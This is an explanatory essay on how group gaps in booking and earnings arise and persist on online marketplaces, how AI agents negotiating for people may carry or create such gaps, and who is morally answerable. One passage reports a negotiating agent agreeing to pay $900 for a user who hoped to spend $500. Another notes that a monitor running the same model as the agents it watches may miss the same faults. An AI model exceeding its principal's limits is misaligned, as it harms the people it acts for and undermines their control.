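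The gap does not seem to arise because African-American teachers offered fewer classes. Their only shortfall was a small one at peak hours from the tenth week, which may have been a response to weak demand. Differences in teaching that the platform did not record are harder to exclude. The researchers calculate that, to explain away the first-week gap, such differences would have to be more than six times as strongly related to bookings as everything they controlled for. This calculation does not settle why the gap later grew. If students discovered during a first class that they preferred some teachers, the gap could widen without any further discrimination. The near-identical ratings are only weak evidence against this, since almost nobody gives fewer than five stars.

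### How a gap can sustain itself

Theories of learning explain how a gap can last even when the two groups are identical and the ratings are honest. In all of these theories, customers learn about a person only by hiring them, so they continue to know least about the group they avoid.

#### Ratings that mean less for one group

Che, Kim and Zhong (2020), in *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets*, model sellers whose quality changes over time. Each seller has a good or a bad mark, and customers sometimes correct a mark that is out of date. Suppose each plumber's work switches between good and poor about once a year, and a customer who finds a wrong mark corrects it half the time. If plumbers with good marks do *n* jobs a year, the share of them who are really good is

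share = (1 + *n*/2) / (2 + *n*/2)

With 16 jobs a year the share is 90 per cent, and with four it is 75 per cent, because fewer customers have had a chance to expose the plumbers whose work has declined. If customers already favour group A's well-rated plumbers, those plumbers do more jobs and their good marks become more reliable, so customers are then right to favour them. The preference stops growing when group A's plumbers are so busy that a customer would do just as well booking someone from group B sooner.

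Bad marks do not have this effect. If customers book group A's badly rated plumbers more often, their bad marks also become more accurate, so fewer of the plumbers who have them are good (10 per cent with 16 jobs a year, against 25 per cent with four). Customers then drift back to group B. Che and colleagues compare the result to a "glass ceiling", because only the well-rated members of the disadvantaged group lose out. An investigator who looked only at badly rated plumbers would therefore find no gap between the groups.

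A gap can sustain itself only when ratings carry a moderate amount of information. If customers rarely correct marks, a good mark means little for either group, and if they almost always correct them, a good mark is reliable for both. Improving the ratings could therefore create a gap before further improvement removes it. Within part of this middle range, equal treatment is also unstable, so a small shift of customers towards one group can grow into a lasting difference.

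#### Bad luck that nobody corrects

In the model in Komiyama and Noda's *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020), employers without prejudice learn from shared records how to interpret each group's qualifications. The groups are identical, but a few early hires from the minority may turn out badly by chance. Employers then underestimate the whole group and stop hiring from it, so the mistake persists, which they call "perpetual underestimation".

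Whether customers keep underestimating a minority group depends on how many rivals each minority candidate faces. Suppose customers undervalue group B so much that they hire its plumber only when every available plumber from group A looks worse than average. With one such rival, this happens half the time, and customers soon correct their estimate. With 20, it happens about once in a million times (½ to the power of 20). The researchers prove that the underestimation corrects itself in the long run when the two groups have equal numbers of candidates, but that a large enough majority creates a substantial chance that it will not. For a million hires, 20 majority candidates for each minority candidate are enough. In this model, a temporary incentive to hire from the minority can end the underestimation.

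#### Good news and bad news

Whether a gap shrinks or widens also depends on whether a job produces mostly good or mostly bad news. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which a firm chooses between two workers who seem almost equally good, and first tries the one who seems slightly better. In research, most news is good, such as a published paper. If the first worker produces none, the firm's opinion of her falls and it soon tries the other, so the initial difference disappears. In a job such as flying aircraft, most news is bad. If nothing goes wrong, the firm's opinion of the first pilot rises and it never tries the second, so the tiny initial difference determines both careers.

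A rating system in which nearly everyone gets five stars resembles the second case, because only a rare bad rating is informative. If so, established teachers on the teaching platform would keep their lead by default. This prediction is an application of the model that neither the model's creators nor Zhang and colleagues tested.

There is less evidence that real employers fall into such traps than there is theory about them. Onuchic cites Benson and Lepage's study of a large American retailer, whose records suggest that managers developed biased beliefs about racial groups from their own hiring experience.

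### Counting by review and counting by week

The same starting gap can shrink or grow, depending on how reviews affect bookings. Suppose new plumbers from group A turn 10 per cent of enquiries into bookings and those from group B turn 7 per cent into bookings. If reviews replace what customers believe about the group, and each review halves the distance between a plumber's booking rate and 20 per cent, group A's rate goes from 10 to 15 to 17.5 per cent and group B's from 7 to 13.5 to 16.75. If each review instead adds half of the plumber's starting rate, an early advantage builds on itself. Group A's rate then goes from 10 to 15 to 20 per cent, and group B's from 7 to 10.5 to 14.

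This compares plumbers with the same number of reviews. But group B's plumbers get their reviews later, because fewer of their enquiries lead to bookings. The last two columns therefore compare plumbers who have received the same number of enquiries. The figures in those columns are averages over many plumbers, assuming every booking produces a review.

| Gap in booking rates, in percentage points | Start | After 1 review | After 2 reviews | After 10 enquiries | After 20 enquiries |
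|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each review halves the distance to 20% | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Each review adds half the starting rate | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 6.4 | 12.6 |

In the first case, the gap halves with every review but has not changed after ten enquiries, because many of group B's plumbers are still waiting for their first booking. A firm would see rapid progress if it plotted bookings against reviews, but almost none if it plotted them against time.

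In the second case, group B's booking rate stays at 70 per cent of group A's among plumbers with equal numbers of reviews, so the gap grows in percentage points but not in proportion. Among plumbers with equal numbers of enquiries, the gap grows in proportion too. Group B's rate falls to 61 per cent of group A's after ten enquiries and to 53 per cent after twenty.

The BlaBlaCar study measures time in reviews and the teaching study measures it in weeks, which may explain part of the difference between their results. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because new students on the teaching platform were less likely to book African-American teachers than other teachers with comparable reputations.

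### Conditions that separate the two outcomes

The two platforms differ in many ways, and neither study varied the features that might explain the contrast. The conditions below are therefore inferred from comparing the studies and the models, none of which established them.

The most important factor is probably who gets the early transactions. BlaBlaCar listed drivers by departure time, so newcomers did not start at the bottom of the page, and a driver who wanted a first passenger could cut the price. Teachers received base pay for each class and appear to have had no similar way to attract a first student. In the home-repair marketplace, the ranking also reduces the number of enquiries group B receives, so the calculation above, which gave both groups the same number, would be too optimistic there.

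The second condition is whether the reputation measures quality or past demand. Passengers gave minority newcomers on BlaBlaCar almost the same first ratings as others (4.92 against 4.94), so each trip was evidence against the low expectations. On the teaching platform, the visible difference was the number of classes taught, which carried forward the effects of earlier discrimination.

Ratings that do vary can be unfair, as they are in the marketplace. Suppose the uneven ratings limit group B's eventual booking rate to 17 per cent instead of group A's 20, and each review halves the distance to the group's own limit. Group B's rate then goes from 7 to 12 to 14.5 per cent, while group A's goes from 10 to 15 to 17.5. The gap stays at 3 points however many reviews both groups collect. More reviews can correct a mistaken expectation, but not a bias in the reviews.

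The gap also depends on whether customers return. On the teaching platform, a student gained in the first week could keep booking for months, so the effects of the early shortage of students accumulated. Passengers who need one ride to Lyon are much less likely to choose the same driver again, and each new passenger judges the driver by their public record. Plumbing probably falls in between, since a householder may call the same plumber again but not every week.

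Customers also have to see the reviews and believe them. BlaBlaCar showed the average rating in its search results, but passengers had to click on a driver to read the full history, and minority drivers' listings received about 10 per cent fewer clicks. Onuchic describes a model by Bartoš and colleagues in which busy employers who reject most applicants spend less time on those from the group they expect to be weaker, so good candidates from that group go unnoticed. People who read the evidence may still respond to it unequally. In *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market*, Rackstraw (2025) found that how employers responded to information about Black and White workers' productivity depended on the employers' implicit biases.

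These conditions suggest that the gap in the marketplace will persist or widen, because the ranking gives early work to plumbers with slightly better averages, the ratings are uneven, and some customers return. The firm can check this forecast with its existing records by following everyone who joined in the same month, including those who left, and plotting their bookings against both review count and weeks since joining. It should also report the share of each group still waiting for a first booking, because a plot by review count shows these plumbers only at zero.

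A favourable result for one group of new users may not last. *The Evolution of Discrimination in Online Markets* reports that Airbnb hosts with distinctively Asian names lost 20 per cent of their guests during the COVID-19 pandemic, relative to hosts with distinctively White names. That cost them between $180 and $330 a month, on a platform where guests had been leaving reviews for years. A gap can also change direction. Averaging new and established users together could have hidden the reversal that Bohren and colleagues found on the mathematics forum.

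## Checking whether these findings hold when AI agents act for people

The evidence so far comes from people who choose, rate and hire for themselves. Some people now leave these tasks to *AI agents*, programs that use a language model to plan, act through other software and adjust to the results. On the plumbers' marketplace, a householder's agent could compare plumbers and haggle with an agent acting for one of them. Experiments give reasons to doubt that using agents would shrink group gaps, even though many agents could run the same model and none would need to know who belongs to which group.

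### How instructions carry differences between people

For *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the economists Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bargained over a used car. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Every participant wrote instructions for both a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Participants earned a bonus of $1 for every $1,000 their two agents won on average. Everyone had the same facts and the same goal, so differences in results had to come from the instructions or from random variation in the language model's output.

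Other participants haggled directly with each other over the same car. The figures below come from *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, eLLMo's summary of the study. eLLMo sells simulated customers, so it has an interest in the result.

| | Agents negotiating | People negotiating |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 299 | 304 |
| Deals that split the $4,000 equally | about 14% | about 35% |
| Variance of outcomes (people = 100) | 116.5 | 100 |
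| Sellers who did better | Women | Men |

A 16.5 per cent higher variance means only about an 8 per cent higher standard deviation. The experiment is therefore better evidence that delegation failed to reduce differences between people than that it greatly increased them.

According to eLLMo, the identity of the two people who wrote the agents' instructions accounted for about 73 per cent of the variation in how the agents divided the money. Imas and colleagues report that the text of the instructions explains 63 per cent, while the writers' measured characteristics, such as gender and personality, explain about 17 per cent. Most of what made one person's agent better than another's was therefore unrelated to any trait the researchers measured, and two women could easily differ more than the average woman and the average man. But even 17 per cent is notable, because the agents knew nothing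 about the writers, so the effect must have come through the wording.

The reversal between men and women shows that a gap measured among people may not hold among their agents. If a marketplace paid women a bonus because they had done worse as sellers, and everyone then switched to agents, the bonus could widen a gap that now favoured women.

Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. They also describe a "specification hazard", the risk that an agent given incomplete instructions will pursue something other than what its user wanted. Agents may exceed even a clear limit. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900.

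In a real market, though, people want different things. A plumber who tells her agent to accept any fair offer and keep customers happy may earn less than a rival and be content with that. An investigator who finds that instructions explain a gap in earnings still has to ask whether the lower earners got what they wanted.

### When the model matters more than the instructions

Imas and colleagues also found that better models made little difference. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by the company that makes the Claude models, suggests that they do matter. Agents for 69 employees traded their real belongings in four parallel versions of a market. In two versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, or Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less.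 The mean price was about $20. In one version, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and in another, Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once the researchers adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in three. Complaints and satisfaction surveys are therefore unlikely to reveal this kind of gap.

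In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), AI agents traded books for employees, and the researchers re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected the negotiations more than the instructions did. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

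The two research teams may disagree less than it seems. If everyone's agent gets a better model, neither side gains an advantage, whereas Anthropic gave different models to people in the same market. Its participants also worked at an AI company and answered a short interview, which leaves less room for differences in skill than writing and repeatedly testing a negotiating plan. On a marketplace where plumbers differ in which models they can afford and how well they write instructions, both could matter, and an investigator should test both.

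### Stereotypes among identical agents

Agents can also come to treat each other unequally even when they do not differ. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, simulated a workplace whose agents had numbers for names and ran on the same model with the same prompts. In each round, the software gave every agent a random task, which succeeded 80 per cent of the time whoever did it. The agents saw the results, exchanged messages and then judged which jobs suited which colleagues. In some runs, a "boss" agent took over assigning tasks, based on what had happened so far.

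Within a single run, the agents came to link particular colleagues strongly with particular jobs. Across all runs the links were spread almost evenly, so they did not reflect real differences between the agents. Luck in early tasks can produce such links. If each agent has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at any task, 41 per cent of agents will succeed at all of their first four tasks and 18 per cent will fail at least twice.

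An index of how far agents tied jobs to one category averaged about 0.7 when tasks were random and 0.9 when the boss assigned them. The index is the largest category's share multiplied by the logarithm of the number of categories, so with four kinds of job these scores correspond to shares of about 51 and 65 per cent. Colleagues who merely remembered who had done what might produce a score similar to the lower one, because an agent that receives four random tasks will, on average, do 53 per cent of them in its most common category. The increase under the boss is better evidence of stereotyping. Guo and Xu also had a language model look for stereotypes in the records, but it found them in 98 to 100 per cent of runs with or without a boss, so this test provides little evidence about what makes them worse.

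These stereotypes attached to individuals and varied from run to run, so no group lost out on average. When Guo and Xu replaced the numbers with names, ages and descriptions of appearance, the links followed familiar social stereotypes instead. The agents linked a 28-year-old man who wore glasses to data science, although his profile listed no qualifications. Group bias came from what the models had learned in training, and interaction added arbitrary favourites. But a real marketplace runs only once, and an accident in its first weeks could last for years, as in Komiyama and Noda's model of employers who stop hiring from a group after a few bad experiences.

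### Reputations in a simulated labour market

Guo and Xu's agents did not compete for income. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated gig market in which agents bid for work and earn a public reputation for each type of task:

reputation = (*r* + *W* × *a*) / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

*r* is the agent's accumulated good performance, *s* its accumulated poor performance, *a* a newcomer's assumed reputation, and *W* the weight of that assumption. A job scored at 0.9 adds 0.9 to *r* and 0.1 to *s*. Both totals shrink by 15 per cent before each addition so that recent work counts for more.

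A newcomer therefore starts at *a*, just as a plumber without reviews starts with whatever customers believe about the group. With *W* set to 1, as in some of the simulations, this assumption still has half the weight after one job. Because old evidence fades, *r* + *s* can never exceed 1/0.15, or about 6.7, so the assumption keeps at least 13 per cent of the weight. The simulations give all agents the same starting value. If a platform instead assumed 0.7 for one group's agents and 0.5 for another's, the gap would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 after one job and eventually settle near 0.026, even if the agents performed identically.

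Reputation then feeds into who gets the work. Leaving aside a random element, the market ranks bids by

score = reputation^0.6 × (budget / bid)^0.4

A newcomer with a reputation of 0.5 must bid about half as much as a rival at 0.8 to match it, since (0.5/0.8)^1.5 is 0.49. The same feedback from ratings to allocation holds back group B's plumbers, and here too newcomers have to cut prices to get their first ratings.

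Agents also lack the limit on capacity that restrains the feedback among people. In the model of ratings by Che and colleagues, group A's lead stops growing when its plumbers are so busy that customers do better to book someone else. An agent can do many jobs at once. Chiu and colleagues found that when agents could take on more work, those with the best reputations took a disproportionate share. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get equal amounts and approaches 1 when one agent gets everything. It was 0.70 with one type of task and fell to 0.24 with 64 types, because agents could find niches. These figures come from 100 agents that chose their actions at random, so they reflect the market's rules and not how language models behave.

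One encouraging feature of the simulation is that an agent that spends a round training also takes a standard test, and the result updates its public reputation, so it can build a record before it has a customer. A platform could test every new agent this way at little cost. Testing a new plumber's work would be harder, and testing the plumber's agent would not measure the plumber's skill.

### How far simulations support claims about real markets

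Chiu and colleagues do not claim to have simulated a complete labour market, and they compare their work to papers on clinical trial methods, which can inform trials without running one. The other experiments are narrow too, with one car, a set of numbered workers and 69 colleagues. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) notes that most earlier research tested agents on single tasks or in pairs, while agents in real markets must handle many kinds of activity among counterparties whose behaviour they cannot see. The models also go out of date quickly. Guo and Xu used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which far more capable ones have since replaced.

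Simulations are most useful for showing that a mechanism can operate and for comparing two rules under otherwise identical conditions. Guo and Xu's experiment refutes the claim that identical agents must end up with equal reputations. It is not enough to predict what group B would lose on a real marketplace, because that depends on which models people use, what they tell those models and how often they intervene.

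### One model behind many decisions

Customers who decide for themselves make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but firms that use copies of one model may all make the same mistake. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes that automated bargaining lets firms negotiate with suppliers they could not afford to deal with individually, which spreads both gains and systematic errors across transactions.

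Suppose each firm's model wrongly rejects 5 per cent of suitable plumbers from group A and 10 per cent from group B, and each plumber applies to five firms. If the firms use different models that make unrelated mistakes, all five reject about one suitable plumber in 100,000 from group B. If they use the same model and it always judges a profile the same way, all five reject one in ten suitable plumbers from group B and one in twenty from group A. The average rejection rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of each firm would find the same gap between the groups and miss the plumbers whom every firm rejects.

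Real errors would overlap less than this, because the firms would write different instructions and, as *Agentic Interactions* shows, instructions can change results greatly. But no instruction reliably removes a leaning the model has in every conversation. The overlap also has an advantage, since correcting one model would correct the decisions of every firm that uses it.

Shared models also weaken some proposed safeguards. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose layers of protection for large networks of agents: market rules, safe individual agents, monitoring and regulation. They argue that the layers together would be robust if their failures were largely uncorrelated. They also note that agents may be copies of a single base model, which they see as helping coordination. But a monitor that runs on the same model as the agents it watches may overlook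 the same things they do.

### Harms that no organisation can reach alone

An agent market can also produce harm even when each agent serves its owner well. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, model agent design as a game in which each designer tries to serve its own user, and show that the stable outcome can be bad for everyone collectively. Suppose designers on the marketplace find that ignoring plumbers rated below 4.88 is a quick way to choose a reliable one. Group B's established plumbers, whose averages settle near 4.87, would lose a few jobs if one agent did this and nearly all their jobs if every agent did. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises a similar concern, that harmless quirks in individual agents could compound into unwanted results for the whole system.

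Whether anyone can detect and correct such a harm depends on who governs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations:

- **Singular governance.** One organisation controls every agent, as when the marketplace runs its own agents to answer enquiries and schedule jobs.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations follow agreed rules in a shared environment. The marketplace is in this position if it sets the rules but customers and plumbers bring their own agents.
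- **Open environments.** Agents deal with each other over public infrastructure with no central authority, as when a householder's agent contacts plumbers' agents directly.

Reid and colleagues argue that the available controls move further beyond each organisation's reach from one situation to the next. The evidence also moves further out of reach. If agents arrange repairs directly, no platform records the outcomes, and each side keeps only its own conversations. Group B could then lose as much work as before, and no one would have enough records to show it. Tomašev and colleagues expect the problem of many hands to arise in large systems of agents too, and warn that central oversight may not be possible.

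### Adapting the search for causes

Where records exist, a gap can be easier to trace with agents than with people. Empiricrafting's notes on its interview with Imas suggest that large-scale audits for discrimination may be easier with models than with humans. A customer asked to choose a plumber again will remember the last time, but an investigator can restart an agent as often as necessary. In Anthropic's four parallel markets, for example, the same bike went on sale repeatedly and only the agents changed.

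The steps for locating and measuring a harm stay the same, but several details need to change.

| Step | When people decide | When agents decide |
|---|---|---|
| List the components | Customers who book and customers who rate | Also the instructions, the model, the software around it and the other side's agent |
| Test a component alone | Observe many people | Run each agent many times, because identical instructions can produce different results |
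| Replace it with something neutral | Shuffle the list | Use standard instructions and try several models, since no model is neutral |
| Judge the sample size | Count customers, allowing for repeated choices | Count different authors and models, as well as conversations |
| Keep records | Listings, bookings and ratings | Also instructions, messages and exact model versions |

Suppose agents now negotiate prices on the marketplace, and group B's plumbers earn £10 less per job than group A's for equally good work. The customers' agents might offer less to group B names, or group B's plumbers might write less effective instructions. The firm re-runs saved negotiations in four versions and gets these gaps:

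| | Names hidden | Names visible |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | £0 | £3 |
| Plumbers' own instructions | £6 | £10 |

Restoring the names adds £3 to the gap when the plumbers' agents have standard instructions and £4 when they have the plumbers' own. Restoring the plumbers' own instructions adds £6 when the names are hidden and £7 when they are visible. The Shapley value, which averages these contributions, attributes £3.50 to the names and £6.50 to the instructions. The firm can keep the names visible and the instructions standard, and run the customers' agents on other models. If the £3 gap disappears on those models, it comes from the original model and not from what thousands of customers wanted.

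If prices for similar jobs have a standard deviation of £20, the firm needs about 700 negotiations per group to detect a £3 gap four times out of five. Software can run these faster than people could, but re-running conversations doesn't increase the number of plumbers who wrote instructions. If only 40 people in group B wrote instructions, the firm can measure precisely how those 40 sets perform and still know little about how group B's plumbers in general would instruct an agent.

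Hiding names may not hide group, either. An author's unstated traits can show in an agent's behaviour, so a customer's agent might respond to differences in the messages it receives. The firm could check by having a model guess each plumber's group from the messages alone. If the model does much better than chance, the £6 gap with names hidden may partly reflect how customers' agents treat group B, and the £6.50 would overstate what better instructions could achieve.

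The firm can run these tests only if it has the agents' instructions and access to the same model versions, but customers may keep the instructions private, and model suppliers replace old versions. The detailed records that Hu and colleagues propose for calculating responsibility would also help. But a log contains only what an agent received, wrote and did, so it may not show why the agent made a choice. If the agent says it chose a plumber for his availability, the firm should change the plumber's name, keep his availability the same, and see whether the choice changes.

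## Deciding who is morally answerable

Once the firm knows how group B's shortfall arises, it still has to decide who should answer for it. Philosophers and legal theorists have proposed four answers: the customers whose small wrongs add up, the firm, everyone who takes part in the process, and nobody. The ranking software is not a candidate. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that blame makes sense only for someone who can be affected by other people's reactions. Porter and colleagues exclude AI systems because such systems cannot choose to act differently.

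### Small wrongs that add up

After 300 jobs, a typical plumber from group B has 39 four-star ratings, and an equally good plumber from group A has 30. About nine customers have therefore withheld a star they would have given to someone from group A. If customers are answerable for the shortfall, it is because of those nine, each of whom did very little.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to ignore an effect just because it is tiny. His draft paper *What We Together Do* (1988) returns to two of the book's examples. In one, many people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, which will take it to wounded men in a desert to share equally. If there are a thousand men, one pint gives each of them too little extra water to notice, but together they get a whole extra pint. In the other, each of many torturers presses a button that imperceptibly increases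 every victim's pain. If such effects did not count, nobody would have a reason to give water and no torturer would be acting wrongly. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* that such acts matter, and she preferred to assess slight harms to large numbers of people, like those after the Chernobyl and Bhopal disasters, as risks.

In the book, Parfit considered explaining the wrong by what the torturers do together, but by 1988 he thought that the effects of single acts were enough to explain it. One of his reasons was that to hold a group answerable we must say who belongs to it, and often we can do that only by checking whose acts had an effect. This applies to the marketplace, where "the customers" is too wide a group because about 290 of the plumber's 300 customers rated her fairly.

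The nine might reply that one star changes nothing. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, answers this kind of excuse with the example of a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens the farm raises, but every twenty-fifth triggers an order for 25 more. A shopper who doesn't know which purchase is his has a 1 in 25 chance of making 25 more chickens suffer, so he should expect to add one chicken's suffering. In general, if *n* acts lead to a harm of size *H* and any one of them is equally likely to have triggered it,

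expected harm of one act = *H* / *n*

On this view the act is wrong if its expected harm is greater than the good it does.

Ratings work in a similar way because the marketplace sorts plumbers by their averages. With 300 ratings, one withheld star lowers an average by 0.0033. If neighbouring plumbers' averages are 0.02 apart, the star has about a one in six chance of moving the plumber down a place. Falling from third to fourth on a list of six cuts the attention she gets by 14 per cent, so her expected loss is about 2.3 per cent. If she earns £3,000 a month through the site, that is about £70 for each month the new order lasts. The customer gains nothing by withholding a star the plumber deserved.

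Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, shows that the expected effect of one act can be far smaller than the average effect. He imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if he sold over 18,000. One extra purchase has almost no chance of pushing sales past 18,000. The marketplace would have a similar buffer if it rounded averages to one decimal place before sorting. Then 4.87 and 4.90 would both become 4.9, and our plumber could lose about six more stars before her place changed. But the nine customers together would not change her place either, so there would be no shortfall to answer for. Whether a star matters depends on the sorting rule, which customers do not choose and may not know.

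Even when a star matters, the customer may not be to blame. Parfit judged blame by what a person intended and had reason to believe, not by the outcome. Most of the nine probably think four stars is a good mark, and may not notice that they would have given another plumber five. A customer who marks her down out of contempt is to blame, and on Parfit's view he is equally to blame whether or not the star costs her a place. But nobody can identify him from the ratings, because 30 of her 39 fours would have been there anyway. *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann, 2014) links harms of this kind to the problem of many hands. In this case, even if we take small acts seriously, we are left with at most a few blameworthy people whom we cannot find, and none of them could close the gap alone.

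### The firm as an agent in its own right

Parfit held that only individuals deserve blame, and that a group's decision is nothing over and above the decisions of its members. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit disagree. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, sets three conditions for holding anyone responsible, whether a person or a group:

- They can form intentions, judge whether their choices are right or wrong, and act on that judgement.
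- They have the information they need to make the judgement, or reasonable access to it.
- They have enough freedom and control to choose.

A random crowd is likely to fail all three. List imagines a freak stampede in a town centre that hurts people although no pedestrian, police officer or local official did anything wrong. The marketplace's customers resemble that crowd, but the firm is more like a person. It has policies and a procedure for revising them, it holds every plumber's ratings, list positions and earnings, and it can change the sorting rule.

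One might prefer to blame a company's employees rather than the company itself. Philosophers often test this view with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the operating company, but List notes that nobody bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the harm. He uses the case to argue that the company itself should be answerable. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* draws the opposite conclusion from the same disaster. It argues that several people were at fault, including a crew member who went to sleep with the doors open, whoever failed to check the doors, and the ship's designers, and that the only difficulty was working out how much each was responsible for. If that is right, a thorough enough investigation would assign all the responsibility to individuals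 and leave none for the company itself.

List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) gives a reason, based on how votes combine, to doubt that patience is always enough. Suppose three managers at the marketplace agree that the firm should change the ranking only if the gap is real and the firm can afford to fix it.

| | Is the gap real? | Is the fix affordable? | Change the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
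| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager's views are consistent. But if the firm takes the majority view on every question, it holds that the gap is real, that the firm can afford to fix it, and that it will do nothing. No manager holds that combination of views, so the fault seems to belong to the firm, which had everything it needed to notice the contradiction. It is plausible that three managers in a room should have seen how their votes combined, but less plausible in a company where analysts measure the gap, engineers control the ranking and managers set the budgets.

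Other writers reject corporate blame altogether. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues that treating corporations as moral agents is a mistake. It attributes the weakness of corporate social responsibility to that mistake and favors treating corporate social responsibility as a political goal instead. Porter and colleagues take a middle position: institutions can be morally responsible, but only through the agency of the people in them. A reviewer can address a demand to the firm on any of these views, but on Porter and colleagues' view, a finding that the firm is to blame should eventually lead to particular people inside it.

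The firm may say that it never intended the shortfall and did not know about it. If it did not intend the shortfall, it was not malicious, but it may still have been negligent. Its ignorance is an excuse only if it could not reasonably have found out, which depends on the date. With the same 99 per cent standard as before, the firm needs at least 2,600 ratings per group to have a four in five chance of detecting that customers rate the groups differently. If it collects 500 ratings per group each month, it probably could not have detected the gap in its second month, however carefully it looked. By the end of its first year, it could have found the gap with one comparison, after asking plumbers which group they belong to or estimating it.

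### A duty for everyone who takes part

The political theorist Iris Marion Young started from harms such as homelessness and sweatshop labour, in which most people involved follow the rules. Himmelreich and Lim's *AI and Structural Injustice* retells her story of Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. She cannot afford to live near her job, so she chooses a flat 45 minutes away and spends her savings on a car. The new landlord then asks for three months' rent in advance, and she and her children face homelessness. The landlords, the developer and the bank's staff may all have treated her decently. Young calls this *structural injustice*. It exists when social processes expose large groups to domination or deprivation while widening other people's opportunities, usually because many people pursue their own goals within accepted rules.

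One website is a small part of what Young meant by a social structure. Her theory applies only weakly if group B's plumbers can easily find customers elsewhere, but much better if most householders in the area find plumbers through the site.

Under Young's *social connection model*, everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust structure shares a duty to change it. The duty is forward-looking and does not imply blame, and people can fulfil it only by acting together. Himmelreich and Lim compare this duty to paying for a friend's laptop after accidentally spilling water on it. They also think people can have a duty to prevent future injustice they did not help cause.

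Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, use Young's model because it assigns duties without first solving the problem of many hands or closing the responsibility gap. They extend responsibility for biased AI from chief executives to ordinary users, but not equally. Young's four considerations for deciding what each person should do give different people on the marketplace different tasks.

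| Consideration | Who it picks out | What they might do |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the process | The firm | Change the sorting rule |
| Privilege, or benefit from the process | Group A's plumbers, who get nearly 30 per cent more attention than an equal share in the six-plumber example | Support a change that will cost them work |
| Interest in changing it | Group B's plumbers | Describe what happens to them and which remedies would help |
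| Collective ability | A trade association | Pool members' earnings records to show the gap |

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, applies the same considerations to the companies that design algorithms. She argues that because only a few people choose the measure of fairness, their responsibility includes asking whether the measure itself contributes to injustice. In her example, a technology company drives up rents in a city and then offers loans through an algorithm that passes a fairness test. A low-paid single mother gets the maximum loan and will probably end up deeper in debt. The marketplace would make a similar mistake if it equalised attention between the two groups while charging fees that group B's plumbers could not afford.

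A shared duty can also be convenient for the powerful. The firm could email its customers, ask them to rate more fairly and announce that everyone has a part to play. If 10,000 people share a duty and nobody deserves blame for neglecting it, nobody in particular has failed when nothing happens. Lin and Chen note that some critics find Young's shared responsibility too vague, and that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to Young's leaving out blame. Nussbaum worried that people could then neglect the duty indefinitely without ever being at fault. Her worry seems right, but the theory is easy to repair by treating long neglect as a fault. Kasirzadeh already allows that we sometimes rightly blame people who do not take such duties seriously.

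Young expected powerful parties to resist change, because they often gain from keeping things as they are. She thought the duty of weaker parties might amount to little more than organising to pressure the powerful. Her account applies only partly here, since the firm presumably earns the same commission whoever gets the job. If the firm resists, the more likely reason is that it fears customers will book less from a different list.

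### Harm that is nobody's fault

In the marketplace's first months, when the firm has too few ratings to see a pattern, group B's loss may be more like List's stampede. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a gap in moral responsibility, even if one existed, would not necessarily be a problem. But the plumbers have lost income, and a person who thinks nobody is to blame can consistently say that someone should make up the loss. Since 1974, for example, New Zealand has had a national scheme that compensates people injured in accidents regardless of who was at fault.

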